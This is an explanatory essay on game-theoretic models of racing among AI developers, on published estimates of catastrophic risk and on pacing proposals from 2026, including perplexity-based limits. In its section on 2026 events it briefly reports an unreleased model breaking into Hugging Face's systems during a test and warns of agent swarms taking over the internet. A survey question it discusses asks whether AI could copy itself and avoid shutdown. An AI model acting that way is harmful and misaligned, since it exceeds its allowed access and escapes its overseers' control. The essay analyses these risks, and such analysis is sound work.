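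The hazard can change as a race goes on, so the model summarises it as an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the safety level the same value. Suppose the discount rate r is 0.10, α − β = 0.05 and g = 0.5, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each year of racing. The effective hazard is then about 4.2 per cent a year. If the firms discounted at 0.20 instead, they would care less about the dangerous later years, so the effective hazard would be about 2.5 per cent and they would behave much like unworried firms.

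### Three ranges of hazard

When two firms are level with each other and with safety, and both race, their profits grow at α − β a year until disaster strikes. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but with no risk of disaster. Pacing together is better for both if the effective hazard exceeds the growth they give up, (1 − g)(α − β).

If its rival will race regardless, a firm that is slightly ahead can avoid the risk by slowing to speed g until the rival catches up. But the rival's progress keeps reducing the firm's profit, so the firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than before. It slows down only if the effective hazard is greater than (1 − g)α.

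With α = 0.12, β = 0.07 and g = 0.5, these two boundaries are 2.5 and 6 per cent a year:

| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Equilibrium | No permanent pacing from a tie on safety |
| 2.5% to 6% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 6% | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

In the middle range, as between the dominance regions of the original game, the same facts can support either restraint or a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. For tied firms, pacing together is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. If a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races, it gets 0.345 by racing too and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up.

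Racing is dangerous even in the lowest range. At a hazard of 2.4 per cent, firms that race for 20 years have a 38 per cent chance of disaster. They race anyway because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

Nor is racing necessarily the only possible outcome in that range. Firms might use more complicated plans that depend on the whole history of play. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is then the only outcome from a tie on safety if a further condition holds:

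r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

Firms must therefore discount the future enough to make a large lead over the rival unattractive. With the numbers above, the right side is 0.386. At a hazard of 1 per cent the left side is 0.11, so the proof doesn't apply. With α = 0.06 and β = 0.01, joint growth is the same but the right side is 0.074, so the proof applies.

Even firms that want to pace won't wait indefinitely for safety to catch up with capability. If the hazard is a constant 5 per cent whenever capability is above safety, two tied firms will pause only if the wait is shorter than about 4.6 years. At 3 per cent, the limit is about 1.2 years. If the wait is longer, racing is worth more to them than pausing, so a pacing agreement reached too late would fail even between firms that would have kept to it earlier.

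Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by matching its speed. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two boundaries to 1 and 2.4 per cent. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero once capability passes safety, instead of jumping, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm's capability.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

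So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In practice, laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh make a new model visible only after a fixed lag. They assume that it earns profit and creates risk only once it is visible. A firm can now race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices and responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close by racing.

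Below the lower boundary, no lag allows permanent pacing, and at or above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any lag. In between, if the hazard always stays below the upper boundary, pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag. For a constant hazard and the numbers used above, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard above safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | None |
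| 2.6% | 0.4 years |
| 3% | 2.0 years |
| 4% | 6.9 years |
| 5% | 14.8 years |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. However, both firms racing is an equilibrium outcome at every positive lag, even when the hazard is high. This result uses Nash equilibrium, a weaker test that doesn't require a firm's plan to make sense after every possible surprise.

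A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this doubt in an earlier model, where stopping is permanent and ends the risk. The results again fall into three ranges, this time according to the probability each firm gives to its rival being willing to stop. In one numerical example, racing until disaster is the only outcome if that probability is below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, two willing firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. At 50 per cent, the chance that two willing firms race until disaster is at most about 4 per cent.

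In this model, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can do harm. At 10 per cent trust, the firms could end up either racing or pacing, but if news travels 60 per cent faster, racing is the only possible outcome. Each firm then prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops.

### What other race models assume about disaster

The earliest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has some level of skill and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the winner's precautions. Suppose there are two teams, each with skill equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, they take full precautions and avoid disaster.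 If each knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If both skills are public, it is 42 per cent, because teams that know they are close in skill take fewer precautions in order to win.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the faster side is likely but not certain to win. Public information then also leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is decisive enough that a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

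Both models concern uncertainty about who is ahead, but everyone in them agrees on how precautions affect the chance of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise treats the harm a misaligned superintelligence would cause as an objective fact. It conjectures that different beliefs about that harm would affect whether a moratorium is rational, but leaves this to future work.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes closest to giving developers different beliefs about disaster. In his basic model, two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and a failure hurts both equally. Each country compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. The loss from disaster is the same either way, so increasing it doesn't deter either country from deploying first.

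Tan then supposes that each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If deployment costs I and a disaster costs D, a side deploys first once the prize exceeds

[I − D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)] / own chance of safety.

With I = 1, D = 10 and an 80 per cent chance of safety on both sides, a side deploys only if the prize is worth at least 1.25. If it thinks its rival's chance is only 75 per cent, a prize of 0.625 is enough, and if D is also raised to 20, it would deploy even without a prize. Fear of disaster therefore speeds up the race when a side thinks itself safer than its rival. But Tan works out this threshold for one side at a time and doesn't solve for an equilibrium between two sides that each think themselves safer. His comparison also leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys, which pacing depends on.

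None of these models gives developers openly different priors about how dangerous the technology is.

### Two firms with different estimates

Fudenberg and Koh's model can be extended to that case, although they don't do so themselves, and the results below are not theirs. Suppose that one firm believes the hazard above safety is a constant 1 per cent a year and the other believes it is 5 per cent. Each knows the other's view and doesn't treat it as evidence. With r = 0.10, joint profit growth of 0.05 and g = 0.5, both firms value pacing together at 1/0.075, or 13.3 times current profit, since neither sees any risk in it. They value racing together differently:

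| Believed hazard | Pacing together | Racing together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 2.5% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 5% | 13.3 | 10.0 |

The firms therefore rank the two paths in opposite order, but this ranking alone doesn't determine how each would respond to the other. With α = 0.12 and β = 0.07, the worried firm would still race against a rival that always races, because 5 per cent is below the upper boundary of 6 per cent. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.03, joint growth is again 0.05 and the ranking is the same, but the upper boundary is 4 per cent, so the worried firm would slow down whenever it was ahead on the safety level.

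When the firms start tied at the safety level, the less worried firm's belief determines whether they race. If that firm races, it sets the frontier itself and expects at least 16.7 whatever its rival does, so it won't settle for 13.3. The worried firm then races too, because the hazard depends only on the leader and pausing would lose it profit without reducing the danger. The worried firm's belief has more influence if it starts ahead. With a lead of one unit and a belief above the upper boundary, it can keep to the safety level for two years before its rival catches up and the race resumes.

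But more disagreement does not always make pacing harder. In the next table, the average belief is always 5 per cent, α = 0.12 and β = 0.07.

| The two firms' beliefs | Can they pace forever from a tie on safety? | Is racing in every situation an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 3% and 7% | Yes | No |
| 1% and 9% | No | No |

With moderate disagreement, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, because the firm at 7 per cent would slow down whenever it was ahead on safety. Both firms still prefer pacing together, and neither can build a lead over a rival that speeds up as soon as it falls behind, though a full proof would also have to check every response after a departure from pacing. With wider disagreement, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium, because from a tie the firm at 1 per cent races and the other follows. Racing in every situation is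 not an equilibrium either, because the firm at 9 per cent would slow down if it were ahead. How far apart the two beliefs are therefore matters less than whether the lower one is above 2.5 per cent.

Even firms that both prefer pacing can disagree about how to get there. If capability is already ahead of safety and safety needs three years to catch up, a firm that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent would wait, but one that puts it at 3 per cent would not. The less patient firm determines the outcome, for the same reason as before.

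Faster safety research could settle some of these disputes without changing either firm's estimate of the risk. With g = 0.9, the lower boundary is 0.5 per cent, so even the firm that puts the risk at 1 per cent would rather pace. A payment from the more worried firm to the less worried one might also work. The firm at 1 per cent thinks it gains 3.3 by racing, and the firm at 5 per cent thinks it loses 3.3. A rival at 6 per cent would expect to lose 4.2, so it could compensate the firm at 1 per cent and still come out ahead.

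The example holds each firm's belief fixed, but a firm that was unsure of the hazard would lower its estimate after each year of racing without disaster, which would tend to move it toward the optimist's view. Pacing provides no such evidence, because neither firm expects a disaster while capability stays within the safety level. The two firms could therefore keep disagreeing for as long as they pace.

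### When one optimist decides for everyone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar problem among people who want only the common good. If any one of them can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment, the group takes the step more often than it should. This is because the most optimistic member decides, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

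Suppose that the true hazard is 5 per cent and that each developer's estimate is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A developer will race if its estimate is below 2.5 per cent, which has about an 11 per cent chance of happening for any one developer. If five frontier developers make independent estimates, the chance that at least one is that low is 43 per cent, and with ten it is 67 per cent. Shared errors reduce this effect, and if all five made the same error, the chance would fall back to 11 per cent.

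Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages members of a group from acting alone. If the five developers followed the majority, for example, they would wrongly race only about 1 per cent of the time. A developer that took the others' estimates as evidence would have its own reason to conform, since being the least worried of five suggests that it has made a mistake. The developers in Kuhle's model have no such reason, because they regard one another's priors as mere opinions. Conformity would also reduce both firms' profits if the optimist were right, because racing is more profitable for both at a true hazard of 1 per cent, though not necessarily better for anybody else.

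Tan presents his result about trust in one's own safety as a version of this curse, but it involves a different kind of disagreement. In the two-hazard example, the firm that thinks AI is less dangerous starts the race, whereas a firm in Tan's model may race because it thinks AI is very dangerous in anyone else's hands. Persuading developers that the hazard is high would help in the first case but could do harm in the second.

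The curse is strongest when a single racer can undo everyone else's restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firms start level and the hazard depends on whichever is ahead. If the other developers could safely tolerate one racer, perhaps because it was far behind, a race would start only if at least two of the five had low estimates, and the chance of that is about 9 per cent.

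## How far apart developers' risk estimates are

To apply these models to real companies, we need to know what their leaders believe. Several people at leading AI developers have published a probability of catastrophe, which the industry calls p(doom), but these estimates rarely refer to the same catastrophe or the same period.

### What people at the leading developers have said

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and gave his own risk estimate. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* includes an estimate from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public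 They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports two estimates from a lecture by Paul Christiano. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his estimate at a conference covered in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes Elon Musk's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists one for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now founder of AMI Labs.

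| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (OpenAI board), November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover, if developers build as fast as they can |
| Christiano, same lecture | Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally within a year |
| Amodei (Anthropic), September 2025 | 25% | AI goes "really, really badly" |
| Musk (xAI), undated | About 20% | "Doom" |
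| Hubinger (Anthropic), September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Nanda (Google DeepMind), undated | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |
| LeCun (AMI Labs), by August 2025 | Below 0.01% | "Doom" |

At face value, Amodei's estimate is at least 2,500 times LeCun's. But these people chose to name a number, so they may not be typical of developers. Other warnings can't be turned into a percentage. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

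The published figures could be too low or too high. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear elsewhere. But Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's post as marketing by a company about to sell shares. A developer may also publish a frightening number to make its rivals hold back.

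Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such numbers aren't based on data. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, agrees that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling". That is a good reason not to treat the estimates as forecasts, but a prior in Kuhle's model doesn't have to be based on data. It only has to guide what a developer does and be known to rivals.

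### One word for many events

When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), he gave the chance that things go really badly. Elsewhere he has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Such a disaster could leave most people alive, so Amodei and Hubinger might hold the same view of the danger. Time spans can also change when estimates are reported. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which Shendruk's article gives as "by 2030".

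Surveys that put several questions to the same people show how much the definition matters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about disasters of different sizes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers:

| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
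| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Not asked | 62% | Not asked |

The median expert's estimate therefore ranges from 0.08 to 62 per cent, depending on the question. In another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic within five years. Those estimates are far higher than the panel's 1 per cent by 2030, but the survey also set a far lower bar for catastrophe, at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

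Risk estimates can depend more on who answers than on small changes in wording. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of the question, three with a median of 5 per cent and one with a median of 10 per cent. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put nearly the same question to their audience, the mean was 50.5 per cent, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

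Two people can also agree on the event and the evidence and still report different numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at one sixth, while someone who counts every possible star would put it at four sixths. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI is ignorance of this kind, which a single probability hides.

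### Priors or evidence

If developers still disagree when they use the same definitions, they may have different priors or different evidence. A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 suggests a way to tell these causes apart. As Bostrom and colleagues state it, rational people with identical priors must have identical estimates if their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge.

To see why, suppose that developers A and B have the same prior, and that it is common knowledge that A puts the risk at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5. Let E be everything that is common knowledge between them. A could have seen any of several things consistent with E, but each must lead A to 20 per cent, or its estimate would not be common knowledge. The probability of catastrophe given E, under the prior, is the average over these possibilities, so it is 20 per cent. The same argument applied to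 B gives 5 per cent. It can't be both, so if the developers have the same prior, these two estimates can't be common knowledge.

The formula for combining a prior with a test shows the difference. Suppose two developers share a prior for θ with mean 0.5 and precision 4, and their private tests, each of precision 1, give results of 1 and 0.25. Their estimates are then 0.6 and 0.45. When they announce these, each can work out the other's test result, and both move to 0.54. If their prior means were instead 0.8 and 0.2, the same tests would lead to estimates of 0.84 and 0.21. Announcing these would again reveal the test results, but the estimates would only move to 0.74 and 0.34. The remaining gap would be due entirely to their different priors.

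Public statements rarely meet the theorem's conditions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human understanding or control. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. But the statement gives no probabilities, so someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 25 per cent could both sign it and learn little about each other's estimates.

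The closest thing to a test of the theorem ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. All of the worried participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. They read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Everyone defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

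| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm of certain kinds within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

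If the two groups had shared a common prior and full common knowledge, their estimates should have matched. The gap narrowed only slightly, and this was partly due to outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

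The table suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about timing and about how much harm AI could do this century. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to disagreements about how soon AI will far surpass humans in every field, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements rested on different priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Both groups knew both facts but disagreed about which was the better guide.

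This evidence is still only suggestive. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, and the participants may not have been as rational as Aumann's theorem requires. People in such projects often keep their views whatever the subject. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported a change of belief. The sceptics also had no obvious reason to defer to the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did equally well on 38 questions from an earlier tournament.

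New evidence may narrow the gap between the groups only slowly. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, one of those expected to narrow it most was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer was expected to shrink the typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Some more recent evidence suggests that views can converge faster. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then rated it again nine months later. Both groups' averages rose, and the gap between them halved, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. But the scale measures the size of AI's effects, so people who agree on a rating can still disagree about catastrophe.

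*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same 2023 question that *Views on AI Existential Risk* drew on. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among human experts. Models learn from much of the same text, so this narrow range is roughly what a shared prior and shared evidence would produce, although many models may simply have learned the most commonly quoted figure.

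Whether developers ought to share a prior is a separate question. Stephen Morris, who co-wrote much of the work on global games, argued in a 1995 essay on the common prior assumption in economics that rationality alone does not require a common prior, because it governs only how people revise their beliefs. The best case for a common prior is that long experience of the same process brings beliefs together. Disagreement is therefore most reasonable about something new, such as superintelligence, which nobody has experienced.

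A recent exchange shows how well-informed people can differ in this way. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to an essay in which Amodei proposed ways to slow AI development. Both support mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. But Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risk "very small". Lifland takes him to mean that this is possible without relying on an international agreement, though Amodei doesn't say so outright.

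Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They also disagree about the value of making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates from his modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That delay could matter if safety researchers needed only a year or two, but it would make little difference if they needed many.

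Nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe, so there is no track record of how long it takes. The dispute therefore seems to be about priors, though differences in evidence may explain some of it, since Amodei can see Anthropic's unpublished results and Lifland can't.

### From a probability to a position in the game

A developer's p(doom) does not by itself determine whether it holds or races. Suppose that developer i puts the probability of catastrophe at p_i and counts it as a loss of L, and that its own restraint would remove a fraction e of the risk. Holding costs it C even if every rival holds, plus a further amount that rises in proportion to the share of rivals who race and reaches B if they all do. Its gain from holding is then

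p_i·e·L − C − B × (share of rivals who race).

Dividing by B gives the original payoff, θ + (share who hold) − 1, so the developer's prior mean is

μ_i = (p_i·e·L − C) / B.

The next table uses hypothetical figures to compare developers that put the risk at 2 per cent with those that put it at 25 per cent. In every row, a developer's restraint removes a tenth of the risk.

| Loss counted (L) | Cost if all hold (C) | Extra cost if all rivals race (B) | μ at 2% | μ at 25% |
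|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | $5 billion | $100 billion | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| $4 trillion | $10 billion | $50 billion | −0.04 | 1.80 |
| $60 trillion | $5 billion | $100 billion | 1.15 | 14.95 |

In the first row, both developers lie between the dominance regions, so they could both hold or both race, even though one's risk estimate is more than twelve times the other's. In the second row, they lie in opposite dominance regions. Whatever anyone else does, the developer at 2 per cent races and the one at 25 per cent holds. In the third row, both count much more of the harm to the rest of the world, and both would hold even if no one else did.

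Disagreement about what restraint achieves matters as much as disagreement about the danger. In the first row, halving e moves the more worried developer from 0.95 to 0.45, exactly as halving its estimate of the risk would. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree widely about the value of restraint.

Under the formula, a developer with μ between 0 and 1 may race because its rivals are racing, even though it would rather everyone stopped. This answers a common complaint about worried insiders. Wilkins, for example, argues that Christiano undermines his own warnings by sitting on OpenAI's board, and asks why researchers who believe such things don't try to stop the work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in support of *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, every leading developer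 has a μ below 1, and none of them would hold back first and lead others to follow.

### What a comparison with 0.399 would require

If developers differ only in p, then σ_μ is the standard deviation of their risk estimates multiplied by e·L/B. In the first row of the table this factor is 4, so a standard deviation of 10 percentage points would reach Kuhle's bound of 0.399. In the second row it would take 5 points, and in the third only 0.7. The same published estimates can therefore put σ_μ well above or well below the bound, depending on e, L and B, which are much harder to find out than p(doom).

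Even a correct standard deviation could mislead, as the 2023 survey of researchers shows. Its median of 5 per cent and mean of 16.2 per cent require a standard deviation of at least 11 points. With the first row's figures, this makes σ_μ at least 0.45, which is above the bound. But half of the researchers answered 5 per cent or less, so half of the values of μ lie between −0.05 and 0.15. The density there averages at least 2.5, above the limit of 1 set by the more reliable test for the game without private signals. A group with these opinions could therefore still have several equilibria for some values of its average view.

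A proper measurement would require asking each developer how likely the same event is over the same period, first if the developer races and then if it holds. The difference between the two answers gives p·e. The developer would also have to put a value on L, C and B, and the answers would have to come from whoever decides whether the company holds. Hubinger's estimate, for example, might differ from the estimates of the executives who set Anthropic's plans.

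The next step would be to separate priors from evidence by collecting the estimates again after the developers had shared their private test results. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.40 remained after sharing, when each developer's prior carried four sixths of the weight. Dividing 0.40 by that fraction recovers the original gap of 0.60. This calculation requires knowing how confident each developer was initially, and surveys seldom measure this. One exception is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other each made up about half of the variation in their forecasts. If the same were true of developers' priors about θ, σ_μ² would equal 1/α_p, and disagreement alone would exceed the bound only if α_p were below about 6.3.

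A shortcut would be to ask each developer what share of its rivals would have to hold before it did. That share is 1 − μ, the threshold in Granovetter's model, so L, e, C and B wouldn't need to be estimated separately. General opinion surveys don't measure it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development, but somebody can favour a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that few of the over 4,000 researchers surveyed named existential risk when asked what worried them most, but this doesn't show how they would respond to a rival's restraint. Developers that want their rivals to hold might not answer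 even the direct question honestly.

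## The limits proposed in 2026

In the second half of 2026, leading developers moved from stating the odds of catastrophe to proposing limits that all of them might follow. The proposals differ in what a developer would have to do, who would check, and what would happen to a developer that refused.

### From July to December

In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* proposed no limit but asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government stepped in. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

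Two events that summer made the subject more urgent. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety rules, as it explained in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and put its largest training run on hold.

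In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
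- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

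In November, Amodei published the second essay that Lifland criticised, which proposed a waiting period for new models. OpenAI took a step like Amodei's first one, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

The proposal closest to a shared threshold came on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores on a measure called perplexity and suggested that developers use it to inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice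 of checking the reasoning that a model writes out. They would then set the next limit.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they proposed successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, each of which a developer could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) reported Anthropic's scores, offered to collaborate, and argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit.

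### What perplexity measures

The first stage of building a language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token, which may be a word or part of one. Its log-perplexity is

−(1/N) × Σ ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next),

where the sum covers all N tokens in the test passage. Perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.5, its log-perplexity over the three is 0.92 and its perplexity is 2.5. It is then about as unsure as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit on perplexity is a floor, and a higher floor is stricter.

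overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last two columns of the table assume natural logarithms.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

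Pachocki extrapolates the last row from recent progress and writes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be. He also doesn't propose 0.70 as the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A developer therefore can't determine the danger from the scale and has to decide which score is too low based on its prior beliefs.

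The measure also has advantages. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

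### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, another name for log-perplexity, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's models show a wider gap:

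| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and prohibited GPT-4.5, although o3 was the more capable of the two.

His other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. Developers could shift the score by changing how they train a model or format the test. They would also have a reason to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites another objection from Anthropic's reply, that developers could use the wait to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit moved.

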